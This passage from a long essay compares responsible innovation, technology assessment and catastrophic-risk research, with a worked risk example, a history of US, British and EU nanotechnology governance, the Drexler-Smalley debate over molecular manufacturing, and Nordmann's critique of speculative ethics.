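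The researchers classified remarks about short-term incentives and rivalry between states as realism. Public health agencies, for example, struggled to get steady funding because politicians treated each emergency as a one-off. Some interviewees blamed a lack of time more than a lack of will, and one compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs.

The interviews were more encouraging on the theme of influence. One interviewee had helped a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, and the change directed significant funding to ethics research relevant to catastrophic risk. The member of Congress the aide worked for had little interest in the subject. Interviewees disagreed about whether to use the term "global catastrophic risk". One said it scared senior leaders and preferred "tail end risk mitigation". Another hoped that within a few years he could use it with a four-star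 general without sounding like a "doomsday prepper".

The fourth theme was governance outside government, where several interviewees saw the best prospects. They mentioned codes of conduct, research funders, investors, and new forums where scientists and regulators could work together. This gives Sundaram some support, but one interviewee had little hope that scientists would do better while their careers depended on other things, and another warned that companies might move to places with weaker rules.

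Nathan and Hyams distinguish between catastrophic risks that drop off the agenda because officials are busy and failures caused by economic or military competition. A well-placed official can help with the first problem, as the change to the directive shows, but the interviewees offered no comparable remedy for the second. They also did not suggest institutions such as a commissioner for future generations, which scholars have proposed to make governments think further ahead. They mostly looked for reform outside the bodies they worked in.

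## How the fields differ, point by point

In April 2014 Nick Beckstead called Miles Brundage to ask how responsible innovation related to possible catastrophes from artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Beckstead was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005 and which did much to establish catastrophic risk as an academic subject. Brundage, a doctoral student of David Guston's at Arizona State University, worked in responsible innovation but had also read most of the institute's work on AI.

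*A conversation with Miles Brundage* (Beckstead, 2014) recorded four differences between the institute and people in responsible innovation and related fields. The institute looked further ahead, concentrated on a few kinds of technology, analysed their risks itself instead of building institutions to handle them, and worried about worst cases. The others tended to do the opposite. These were largely the impressions of Brundage, a student who said he did not know all the disciplines involved well.

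### Time horizon

In 2014 the institute often considered periods of 20 years or more, while people in responsible innovation mostly dealt with work that laboratories were already doing or would soon do. Brundage thought they kept to the near term partly because they doubted that anyone could think usefully so far ahead.

The gap has narrowed, mainly because research on catastrophic risk now covers the near future too. The first official US assessment of global catastrophic risk, by the research organisation RAND (2024), covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each, RAND considered whether the risk was likely to change in the next decade. The field still takes a longer view, since Jehn, Engler and colleagues, in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, describe the same assessment as an attempt to look 30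 years ahead.

Responsible innovation can still be very short-term in practice. The section on it in *Artificial Intelligence for Collective Intelligence* (2024), a British research strategy, covers vetting partner organisations, protecting sensitive data and taking part in public debate about AI. These precautions are sensible, but nearly all of them concern the conduct of the project itself. One strategy can't represent the whole field, though this one suggests that Brundage's description still fits some of the field's everyday work.

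### Unit of analysis

Researchers in Brundage's field studied how to bring social and ethical concerns into research on any technology, while those at the institute studied the possible effects of a few particular technologies.

This difference has weakened. Jehn and colleagues searched for every document that mentioned global catastrophic or existential risk, and sorted the relevant ones into ten clusters by their shared references. The field has moved from studying hazards one at a time towards asking what makes societies vulnerable to many of them, though some clusters still deal with a single danger, such as AI or pandemics. One cluster, which began in 2015, deals largely with how to feed people if something blocked the sunlight. It includes studies of food from microbes and leaves, which would be useful whether the cause was a volcano or a nuclear war.

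Brundage later joined the Future of Humanity Institute and wrote his 2019 dissertation about a single technology, AI. He argued that responsible innovation needed adapting to AI because AI, like electricity, has uses almost everywhere.

### Building capacity or analysing risks

The contrast between building capacity and analysing particular risks was never complete. *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a policy brief from the institute by Beckstead, Bostrom and colleagues, includes proposals under the heading "Establishing safe governance and culture".

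It has since become less true of institutions. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, but according to the institute's website, AI companies, government agencies and nonprofits now pursue the topics it once studied at the margins of a philosophy department. That is the institute's own account of its legacy, but part of it has independent support. In 2022, Congress passed a law that required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate the assessment RAND carried out (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). The law gave the government a duty to analyse catastrophic risks, which is a modest capacity because an assessment doesn't reduce a risk unless somebody acts on it.

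The published research has changed less. Jehn and colleagues found that governance's share of the literature had steadily shrunk, and that only a few documents examined the role of innovation in existential risk. One of these documents proposed combining Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things with citizens' assemblies, which is close to what a scholar of responsible innovation might suggest.

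Capacity can also go unused. Britain had spent over a decade building its capacity for responsible innovation, but Inglesant (2025) warned that the AI boom threatened to run "like a steamroller" over responsible innovation. Writing as a campaigner in *Responsible AI*, an article for Scientists for Global Responsibility, he thought the British government was pushing societal concerns aside to become an "AI maker".

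### Typical and worst cases

Brundage's remaining contrast has held up best. He said much technology assessment dealt with median outcomes, while existential risk concerned the worst ones. He also knew of no framework for a world in which very small, unorganised groups could threaten everyone. Bostrom has since analysed that danger as a Type 1 vulnerability, and he had reservations about the surveillance that full protection would require.

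Researchers were still arguing for more attention to worst cases in 2026. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream tests of AI systems report average performance, while safety research should set upper bounds on how likely and how bad the worst outcomes could be. An average is a poor guide when losses are "fat-tailed", meaning that extreme losses, though rare, happen often enough to outweigh all the ordinary ones.

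The same paper gives a reason to qualify Brundage's claim. Nuclear regulators require several independent layers of protection and continuous checks on the assumptions behind the safety case, and they state how uncertain their estimates are, rather than judging a reactor by its expected outcome. Planning for rare disasters was therefore part of some technology governance long before 2014. However, nuclear engineers mostly guard against accidents, whereas AI developers also have to consider people, and perhaps systems, that try to get round the safeguards.

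*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes two problems with defining AI safety as only the prevention of future catastrophes. Researchers could justify work on today's systems only by showing that it reduced the risk of a later catastrophe, even though present and future harms may have much in common. Companies could also talk about distant dangers while resisting effective rules on present ones.

### How far the fields now engage with each other

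In 2014 Brundage guessed that most people in his area either had not heard of the institute or grouped it with other long-range forecasting. That is probably no longer true. The Centre for Responsible Innovation at University College London has surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most don't seem to be concerned about it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI in *AI going rogue?*. Both projects are largely about what people believe, which fits Brundage's remark that social scientists tended to treat apocalyptic visions as something to explain.

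*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety, two fields divided in a similar way to those compared here. The ethics papers mostly dealt with injustice and tangible harm, and the safety papers with risks from the capabilities of AI systems. About 95% of the papers, as scored by a language model, did not engage with the tensions between the two fields. Of the 163 that did, 59 tried to connect the two sides' problems and 32 set out to discredit the other side. The 95% is not a measure of hostility, because someone writing a narrow technical paper may have had no reason to mention the other field. The two groups also shared several concerns, including transparency and weak governance.

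### The fields side by side

The table gives each field's usual position. Individual scholars differ, and so do whole traditions within a field.

| Field | Main question | Time horizon | Case planned for | Who should decide | Preferred instrument | Attitude to openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsible innovation** | Why do this research, and who gains from it? | The life of a project and its first uses | Plausible social effects, including unintended uses | Researchers and funders, together with the public | Public dialogue and stage gates | Strongly in favour, both of publishing results and of discussing motives |
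| **Technology assessment and anticipatory governance** | What might this technology do, and how can society prepare? | A few years for most assessments, longer for scenarios | Likely effects in assessments, several plausible futures in scenarios | Politicians, after hearing from experts and sometimes citizens | Reports, scenarios and social scientists in laboratories | In favour, since public reports and debate are part of the method |
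| **Emerging-technology governance** | Which rules apply, and who can enforce them? | From early development until the rules need revising | Foreseeable harms, and rare accidents in fields such as nuclear power | Legislators and regulators, with industry and others writing soft law | A mixture of statutes, standards and soft law | Generally in favour, with exceptions for security and trade secrets |
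| **Catastrophic-risk research** | How could this cause a global disaster, and what would prevent it? | Decades or longer, but now also the next few years | The worst case that is scientifically plausible | Disputed, with experts influential in practice | Advance controls, protective technologies and international agreements | Conditional, because some true information is dangerous |

The differences over who should decide are partly about whose values count. Cremer and Kemp point out that researchers who define existential risk as a loss of future value have to adopt some group's view of what is valuable. Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. The US law of 2022 avoids most of this difficulty by defining existential risk as the potential for human extinction, but that definition leaves out a permanent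 collapse that some people survive.

The concern about one group's values is practical because the people who write about catastrophic risk are not very varied. Jehn and colleagues estimated from first names that about three-quarters of the authors were men, and found that authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60% of the publications. A scholar of responsible innovation would see this as a failure of inclusion. These authors could easily overlook harms that mostly affect other people, though this doesn't show that they are wrong about pandemics or AI.

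The fields' preferred instruments may be converging, at least for AI. *Responsible Innovation and accelerated AI development* (2025), from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative, considers what to do if responsible innovation falls short. Its suggestions include treaties to limit the computing power used for AI and an international agency to monitor how developers train their models. These would impose outside control on developers, whereas the usual methods of responsible innovation rely heavily on researchers' willingness to reflect and respond.

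The fields differ more sharply on openness. The European Union made open access one of its keys to responsible research, while people who study catastrophic risk worry about information hazards. Brundage argued in his dissertation that work on responsible innovation had neglected the difficulties of publishing general-purpose AI systems. He had been involved in the release of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in stages, starting with the smaller versions. Less than an hour after the largest version came out in November 2019, a free website offered it to anybody with an internet connection. A developer that regretted such a release could do very little about it.

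A project can be open about its purpose without publishing everything it produces, so the conflict is smaller than it first appears. A laboratory could tell the public that it was altering a virus, explain why and let outsiders question the plan, while withholding the method.

### An example with two technologies

Suppose technology A kills 100 people every year for certain. Technology B kills nobody in most years, but has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a billion people.

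Someone who planned for the median case would consider A worse, because its median harm is 100 deaths a year and B's is zero. B's median stays at zero over any period shorter than about 69,000 years, which is how long it takes for a disaster to become more likely than not. Someone who compared expected deaths would consider B worse, because a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a billion deaths gives an expected 10,000 deaths a year, a hundred times as many as A.

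Neither ranking is enough to decide what to do. A scholar of responsible innovation would ask who dies and who benefits. If A's victims were all workers in one industry, for example, the number 100 would not show this injustice. She would also ask what B was for and whether people could get the same benefit another way.

A technology assessor would look for the way B could kill a billion people and for a design that would prevent it. A team practising anticipatory governance might write scenarios in which B became cheap and thousands of people owned it, then look for decisions that would be useful in every scenario.

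A governance scholar would ask who has authority over each technology. One country could probably deal with A through safety standards and compensation. For B, requiring a licence before use would make more sense, and countries would need to cooperate because a ban in one country wouldn't protect its people from a disaster that began in another.

A researcher on catastrophic risk would ask whether a billion deaths was the limit and whether the survivors could recover. They would also ask whether the 1 in 100,000 figure covered only accidents, since a figure for accidents is little help in judging what an attacker might do.

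He should then ask where the 1 in 100,000 came from. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

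Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument for B's safety is flawed, and that the yearly risk would then be 1 in 100. Both figures are invented, but a real analyst would also have to guess them. The total yearly risk is (0.00001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01), or about 0.00011. Expected deaths rise from 10,000 a year to about 110,000, and more than nine-tenths of them come from the case where the argument is flawed. This is why Ord and colleagues regard an estimate as suspect when the chance of a flaw in the argument is far larger than the estimate itself.

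The error could also go the other way. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent discusses the fear that a particle collider called RHIC might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that could destroy the Earth. Two groups of physicists had calculated upper limits on the risk from the absence of natural effects they would have expected to see if it were larger. Kent stresses that such a limit is not an estimate of the true risk, which could be zero, and would be if current theory was right.

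If 1 in 100,000 were only an upper limit on B's yearly risk, 10,000 would also be an upper limit on its expected deaths. B would cause fewer deaths than A on average if its true yearly risk were below 1 in 10 million. It would be hard to tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10 million by experience, because a technology with the higher risk would have a 99.9% chance of causing no disaster in a century, and one with the lower risk would have a 99.999% chance.

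An unreliable probability therefore weakens the claim that B is worse, but it doesn't show that B is safe. Kent advises making worst-case assumptions when judging whether an upper limit on a risk is reassuring enough, and combining that limit with other arguments if it is too weak alone. This seems right for B, particularly if people could manage without B. In the meantime, a government would have no reason to neglect A, which is certain to harm people.

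### What the fields share

None of these fields treats the path of technology as fixed. Differential technology development depends on this, since nobody could put protective technologies first if every technology had a fixed date of arrival. Brundage told Beckstead that science and technology studies could give people worried about catastrophe a better sense of which technological developments are inevitable. But Cremer and Kemp's charge of determinism suggests that the fields don't fully agree, and scholars of responsible innovation are more willing to ask whether anyone should develop a technology at all.

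The fields also agree that early choices matter, for the reasons in Collingridge's dilemma. For B, there may be no later opportunity.

Holding people liable for harm afterwards is therefore not enough. Jehn and colleagues summarise an argument by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener that the law does too little to deter catastrophes, because the penal system might not survive one. He adds that people tend to overlook risks they have never experienced, and that a huge number of deaths moves them less than the details of a single death. As a result, voters may not demand the early action that would make up for weak deterrence.

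Liability could still help if someone had to account for its cost in advance. *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) describes a researcher who is creating a virus more dangerous than any in nature. She is already careful because her own life is at risk, and the question is how much more careful she will be because an accident could kill hundreds of millions of other people. If she had to buy insurance, an insurer would need to examine the laboratory and price the risk before she began. But no insurer could pay for hundreds of millions of deaths, so the price would probably be too low unless a government backed the policy.

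## Nanotechnology as the first large application

The Human Genome Project paid ethicists to work alongside the science. With nanotechnology, the US Congress went further and told the research programme to build social and ethical concerns into the science itself. Funders in Britain and the European Union tried similar approaches within a few years, so nanotechnology shows what these fields did once they had funding and a mandate.

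Nanotechnology is the study and manipulation of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). In the early 2000s people used the word for two very different things. One was making tiny particles and structures, which companies were already putting into products. The other was molecular manufacturing, a proposal for factories made of molecules that would build large objects with every atom in a planned position. Fears of global catastrophe were mostly about molecular manufacturing, but most of the money went to work on tiny particles and structures.

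### What Congress heard and what it required

In April 2003 four witnesses testified at a House Committee on Science hearing, published as *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). They were the inventor Ray Kurzweil; Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a Rice University centre that studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment; the political theorist Langdon Winner; and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit founded in 1986 to prepare for molecular manufacturing.

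Winner supported research on social effects but warned against a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act". He thought professional ethicists drifted towards comfortable questions, and complained that bioethicists "rarely say 'no'". He proposed panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much as juries are. A month later he told the newsletter NetFuture (*Issue #145*, 2003) that, to everybody's surprise, the House bill included his proposal.

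The committee also had evidence that asking for social research was not enough. In 2001 the National Science Foundation (NSF) had invited proposals on the social implications of nanotechnology, but it received few and funded none. A National Academy of Sciences review blamed the way NSF had set up the competition, which made social scientists compete with physicists and engineers for the same money and had no social scientists on its review committees.

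The President signed the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) that December. It required the national programme to:

- set up research to identify ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns;
- make its interdisciplinary research centres address those concerns;
- integrate this work with the technical research "insofar as possible";
- hold regular public discussions, through citizens' panels and consensus conferences for example.

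Congress chose subjects that researchers on catastrophic risk would have chosen. It named two concerns, the enhancement of human intelligence and "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It also ordered a study of responsible development that was to cover self-replicating machines, their release into the environment and defensive technologies.

The same list of duties required the programme to accelerate private companies' use of nanotechnology. Fisher and Mahajan (2006) argue in *Contradictory intent?* that Congress never resolved the conflict between developing the technology quickly and stopping to consider the consequences. They note that the House committee defeated an amendment to reserve at least 5% of the money for research on societal and ethical implications. The Act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years, so 5% would have been roughly $184 million. The Environmental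 Protection Agency's share of the authorised total was less than 1%.

### The two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society

The Act led to two national centres, which opened in 2005. Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology* reports that NSF gave $6.2 million to Arizona State University and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara, out of $14.3 million in five-year grants. Per year, these grants came to roughly 0.3% of federal spending on nanotechnology, which was then about $1 billion a year. NSF also paid for some smaller projects, but the total was probably still far below what the defeated amendment would have provided. Arizona State later received another $6.5 million for five more years, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society*. NSF's support for both centres ended in 2016.

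The Arizona centre, led by David Guston, became the main base of anticipatory governance. Its staff mapped nanotechnology research, studied public opinion, ran public deliberations and an annual winter school, and placed social scientists in laboratories. The Santa Barbara centre had research groups on the origins of nanotechnology, on innovation and on risk. *Exploring Nanotechnology's Origins, Institutions, and Communities* (McCray, Mody and colleagues, 2016) presents the origins group's work as a ten-year experiment in large-scale collaborative research.

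The Arizona centre did well academically. In *Research Network Emergence*, Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2019) examined social science publications on nanotechnology up to March 2013 and found that the centre's papers made up more than a tenth of the total and attracted 14% of the citations. The centre's researchers had written with colleagues in 29 American states and 22 countries. Before the centres matured, social scientists writing about nanotechnology had been more likely to cite scientists and visionaries than each other, so forming a connected group of scholars was an achievement.

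However, citation counts can't show whether societal concerns influenced the technology, as Congress had wanted them to. Two of the four authors also listed Arizona State among their affiliations. The best evidence of influence is still the changes that visiting scholars recorded in individual laboratories, despite the limits of those studies. The duty to integrate social research didn't spread to other American programmes. Brundage told Beckstead that the BRAIN Initiative, a federal neuroscience programme, had paid "lip service" to ethics without building it into the research.

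### Risk registers in Britain

In 2009 the British funder EPSRC tried a more direct approach when Richard Owen, who later co-wrote the responsible innovation framework, persuaded it to require a risk register from applicants to a call for proposals on using nanoscience to capture and use carbon dioxide. This was the first time EPSRC had required one. Applicants had to list the possible effects of their research on health, society and the environment, and judge how serious and how uncertain each one was. Owen and Nicola Goldberg published the results in 2010.

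Applicants filled in the registers cautiously. In EPSRC's workshop summary (2010), most of the risks concerned researchers' own health, for example from making or handling nanomaterials. Applicants identified few effects on the environment and none on society. It is hard to believe that their projects would have had no effects on society, since they were proposing to change how the world deals with carbon dioxide.

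The register format probably contributed to this. Grant applicants have more reason to list hazards that a fume cupboard can control than to tell the funder that success might weaken the case for cutting emissions. A register also suits effects that people can already identify with some confidence, and most of the important effects can't be identified that way early in a technology's life.

Some applicants did better by offering a process instead of a longer list. They proposed to look for effects as the work went on, ask the public whether those effects were acceptable, and use the answers to guide the research. Their teams tended to combine engineers with natural and social scientists. EPSRC did not report how many researchers applied, so the summary doesn't show how common these proposals were.

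Reviewers assessed the registers, and the funding panel treated them as a secondary criterion. The summary mentions no proposal that won or lost funding because of its register. Workshop participants wanted to continue the approach, but across whole programmes rather than single projects. The stage gate for SPICE, which followed soon afterwards, was much stronger because it could delay the work.

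### The European code of conduct

The European Commission's *Code of conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2008) had seven principles: meaning, sustainability, precaution, inclusiveness, excellence, innovation and accountability. The principle of meaning was roughly that the public should be able to understand the research and see its point. The code was a recommendation to member states, so it was soft law.

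The EU-funded NanoCode project consulted more than 400 people in research, industry, government and campaigning groups to find out how the code was working. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, only about half of the relevant people in research, industry and public authorities knew that the code existed. Most of those consulted agreed with its principles, but few organisations had adopted it. Many said that they already followed the principles "implicitly", which was easy to claim because the code had no test of compliance.

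The code was too general to follow and carried no reward or penalty. Some scientists also objected to the term "accountability", which the French and German versions translated as "responsibility". Readers took this to mean that scientists might be legally liable for what other people later did with their results. The NanoCode team proposed turning the code into a voluntary standard with checkable criteria. It also considered giving researchers who complied priority for public funding, but this idea was controversial. The team advised against publicising the existing code until the Commission had revised it.

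The code's principles had more influence on policy than on laboratories. The NanoCode team recommended extending them to all new technologies, and Nanowerk's *The EU code of conduct for nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2013) describes the Commission's 2012 initiative on responsible research and innovation as taking the same approach. The EU therefore extended the principles to all of science while the nanotechnology code, their first trial, was still failing to attract users.

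### Molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularized molecular manufacturing with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Living cells already build things with molecular machines such as the ribosome, which reads genetic instructions and joins amino acids into a protein. Drexler proposed artificial machines that would bring reactive molecules together in chosen positions. Peterson told Congress to picture a factory with conveyor belts and robotic arms a few nanometres across. She showed the committee designs for a gear and the tip of an arm, which she said nobody could yet build.

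A machine that could build almost anything might also build a copy of itself. Drexler imagined a replicator that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, as does each of its copies. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion machines. The growth would stop when they ran out of materials or energy. They could threaten the planet only if they could use materials and energy found in nature, as bacteria do. This scenario became known as "grey goo". The computer scientist Bill Joy brought such fears to a wide audience in a 2000 article, and Michael Crichton used them in his 2002 novel *Prey*.

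The Foresight Institute had already drafted guidelines to prevent such an accident. Their central rule is that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A designer could ensure this by making the machine depend on a fuel or component that doesn't occur in nature. The guidelines also discourage designs that could evolve, and recommend encrypting a machine's instructions so that a copying error would make them useless.

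These rules are a rare example of soft law written decades before the technology might exist, when following it requires almost no sacrifice. They would help against careless engineers but not against somebody who wanted to do harm. Peterson herself considered deliberate abuse the most serious problem, and listed the rapid manufacture of conventional weapons, surveillance of whole populations with tiny sensors, and "smart" chemical weapons.

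Her solution was to develop molecular manufacturing faster, through an open, international project. In 2003 such a project would have to be large, so other countries could see and monitor it. As laboratory tools improved, a small group might be able to do the same work in secret. By one estimate, the project could succeed in 10 to 15 years. Her argument depends on the technology being certain to arrive, and she called its progress "inexorable". In written evidence to the same hearing, Winner described claims of inevitability as a "clever ploy" that promoters use to exclude everyone else from the decision.

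### The exchange between Drexler and Smalley

The argument over whether molecular manufacturing was possible peaked in the month the Act became law, when Richard Smalley and Drexler debated it in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley, a chemist at Rice, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule.

Smalley argued in 2001 that a robotic arm could not build with single atoms. He said its fingers would be too big to fit into the space where a reaction happens, because they would be made of atoms too, and that the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would position whole reactive molecules, and he cited ribosomes as proof that molecular machines could build things without fingers.

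Smalley then objected that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that nothing that lives in water makes steel or silicon chips. He asked what would guide the reactions if Drexler's machines worked without water. Drexler answered that the machinery would, by holding the molecules in the right positions. Smalley didn't believe that pushing two molecules together would reliably produce the intended reaction. He also accused Drexler and his followers of frightening children with stories of self-replicating robots.

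Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. But Smalley was right that nobody had demonstrated the necessary chemistry, and computer designs could not settle whether it would work.

Chris Phoenix and Drexler changed the safety debate with a 2004 paper arguing that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines. A desktop factory could use many small machines fixed in place, each doing one job, and join their products into larger and larger parts. Such a factory could make the parts for another factory if somebody supplied the instructions and chemicals, so production could still grow very quickly. But no single machine would carry everything it needed to copy itself, just as a lathe can make parts for another lathe but can't reproduce on its own. A runaway replicator would therefore exist only if someone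 deliberately designed one, which would be very difficult.

If they were right, an arms race or deliberate misuse was a more serious danger than grey goo. The Foresight guidelines would then matter less than arms control, which is much harder to achieve than safe engineering.

### Why governance turned to nanoparticles

Peterson had asked Congress for a review in which supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing would present their technical cases to unbiased physicists. The Act instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, as soap molecules do in water. The National Research Council still considered molecular manufacturing in its 2006 report. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually achieve, and it recommended funding experiments that might provide an answer, which was sensible but gave regulators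 nothing to act on.

Nanoparticles were a much more practical subject. They were already in laboratories and factories, scientists could test them on cells and animals, and government agencies had powers to regulate hazardous chemicals. The industry also had a motive to support this work, because evidence on safety might reassure people, whereas a public discussion of grey goo probably would not. Fisher and Mahajan describe a widespread fear that the public would reject nanotechnology as Europeans had rejected genetically modified food. In testimony quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Colvin said that ignorance of the long-term costs "could cripple the field".

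Brundage told Beckstead that many people in his area saw the debate between Drexler and Smalley as a warning against focusing on the distant future. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann developed similar doubts into a general critique of speculative ethics.

Researchers learned much about real hazards as a result. In 2008, for example, Craig Poland and colleagues found that long carbon nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused inflammation like that from long asbestos fibres. People who make or handle nanotubes can use that knowledge to protect themselves. Neglecting those workers to study machines that might never exist would have been hard to defend.

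But hardly anyone in governance kept asking the questions Congress had raised about molecular manufacturing. They could have monitored the technology without predicting its arrival. The Act already required an outside review of the programme every three years, and the reviewers could have asked a few chemists whether anyone had demonstrated the missing steps. They could also have asked what governments would do about weapons if somebody had. This would have cost very little compared with the research on toxicity, and it would have given governance scholars some practice with a danger that might be global and irreversible, which nanoparticles gave them little reason to consider.

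### Nanotechnology policy and molecular manufacturing by 2026

American nanotechnology policy is still based on the 2003 Act, which Congress amended in December 2022. Many of the Act's provisions have no expiry date, but the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* notes that its authorisations of agency funding ended with the 2008 fiscal year. Nanotechnology research has since depended on ordinary annual budgets. The two centres that did most to carry out the Act's provisions on society lost their NSF funding a decade ago. An international society founded by scholars of nanotechnology has replaced "Nanoscience" in its name with "New" and now covers emerging technologies in general.

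By 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated a molecular factory of the kind Peterson described. Researchers can move single atoms with a microscope, and chemists have built simple molecular motors, but neither is close to a machine that assembles large products. The nearest progress may be in biology. In his first paper on the subject, in 1981, Drexler suggested designing new proteins as a route to molecular machinery. Scientists can now design proteins on a computer, and this work earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Most people would call the work biotechnology, so officials watching for molecular manufacturing under the heading of nanotechnology could easily miss it.

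## The dispute over planning for speculative technologies

Governance scholars who turned away from molecular manufacturing could cite a philosophical argument as well as practical reasons. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objected to what he called speculative ethics, debating the rights and wrongs of technologies that may never exist. His main target was human enhancement, the hope that technology will give people new senses, much greater intelligence or even immortality. He criticised opponents as much as supporters because he thought both made the same doubtful future seem more credible.

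### Nordmann's three premises

Nordmann's argument has three premises:

1. Speculative ethicists begin with something that might happen and end by treating it as something that will.
2. People have a limited capacity for ethical concern, so concern about incredible futures comes at the expense of present problems.
3. Questions about radically enhanced humans are unintelligible, because nobody can imagine being something other than what we are.

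He calls the error in the first premise "foreshortening" the conditional. For example, if doctors could ever stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. The foreshortened version drops the "if" and treats anyone who doubts that the research will succeed as already complicit in murder, which turns a remote possibility into a duty to fund the research.

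Foreshortening is a mistake, but people can plan for a possible future without making it. A family that insures its house doesn't assume that the house will burn down. One of Nordmann's examples of the mistake is also doubtful. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years, because assuming that they were impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Nordmann accused him of treating two uncertain outcomes as equally likely. It is easy to read Bostrom's wording that way, but he concluded only that people should consider the possibility.

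To support the premise that ethical concern is scarce, Nordmann listed technologies he thought deserved more attention. One was deep-brain stimulation, in which doctors use implanted electrodes to treat tremors and severe depression. It was already changing patients' moods at the flick of a switch while ethicists discussed machines that might one day read thoughts. He also listed electronic tags that track objects, and new materials, which he expected to be as important as plastics were in the twentieth century.

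Nordmann thought people had handled global warming better, because they first confirmed that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to stop it. He wrote that nobody was calling for ethical consideration of life in a world under water. That is no longer true. In 2023 Australia signed a treaty that lets up to 280 people a year move there from Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific country threatened by rising seas. Governments can evidently prepare for a bad outcome while still trying to prevent it.

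The premise about intelligibility concerns what would count as an improvement. Nordmann asks whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and answers that nobody is in a position to judge. This premise may be a good objection to enhancement, but it has little force against worries about catastrophe, because people understand what it would mean for everyone to die.

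Nordmann accepted fantastic scenarios as philosophical thought experiments, provided that nobody believed them. He also thought people could recognise a reasonable extrapolation by checking whether anyone is currently funding research on the strength of it. Human-level AI is now a proper subject for ethics by that test, since several companies raise money with the stated aim of building it. Nordmann would probably begin by asking why anyone should accept that aim. Researchers in responsible innovation ask the same question about purpose, and people can ask it while preparing for the possibility that the companies succeed.

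### Roache's reply and Grunwald's middle position

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, answered Nordmann in 2008. She argued that ethicists should concentrate on whatever would do most to protect or promote what is valuable, and that worrying about speculation distracted from this. Their priorities should therefore depend on how much is at stake as well as how likely an outcome is. Refusing to discuss anything too speculative, she argued, would leave scientists without ethical guidance on some of their most important choices. She also noted that people's judgements of likelihood depend partly on whether they like an outcome and find it familiar, so a rule against unlikely scenarios could exclude some that are merely unwelcome.

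Roache is right that a low probability is not enough reason to ignore something, but her rule is hard to apply because nobody has a reliable probability for most of these scenarios. The number of people already studying each subject also matters, in a way that supports Roache more than Nordmann. If a thousand ethicists study a present problem and nobody studies a possible catastrophe, moving one of them barely reduces the work on the present problem. If most of them have already moved, as Nordmann feared had happened in the ethics of nanotechnology, moving another reduces the remaining work much more. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how many people were already working on each subject, and somebody could have counted them.

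The German philosopher Armin Grunwald, a leading figure in technology assessment, took a middle position in 2010 and developed it in a later book. He accepts speculation about new technologies if people examine what kind of knowledge lies behind each claim about the future and do not present the result as applied ethics, the branch of ethics that guides decisions. He calls this work explorative philosophy. Its purpose is to understand what a vision of the future means, what it assumes about human beings and how much anyone knows about it.

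An explorative philosopher studying a thought-reading machine might separate what electrodes can already detect from what engineers expect soon and what is guesswork. She could then ask why people find the idea frightening, but she would not draft a privacy law. Separating exploration from preparation in this way avoids foreshortening, but it leaves open when one should give way to the other. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, suggest that speculation can be a first step before more practical work on a topic. For a catastrophic technology, that practical work could easily start too late.

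### Whether responsible innovation needs futures

The dispute reached responsible innovation in 2014, in the first issue of the field's journal. In "Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation", Nordmann questioned the seemingly obvious idea that responsible innovation requires anticipatory governance, which he described as a kind of preparedness that depends on knowledge of what may come from emerging technologies. Cynthia Selin, who had worked on scenarios at Arizona State University, defended the study of futures in a reply, "On not forgetting futures".

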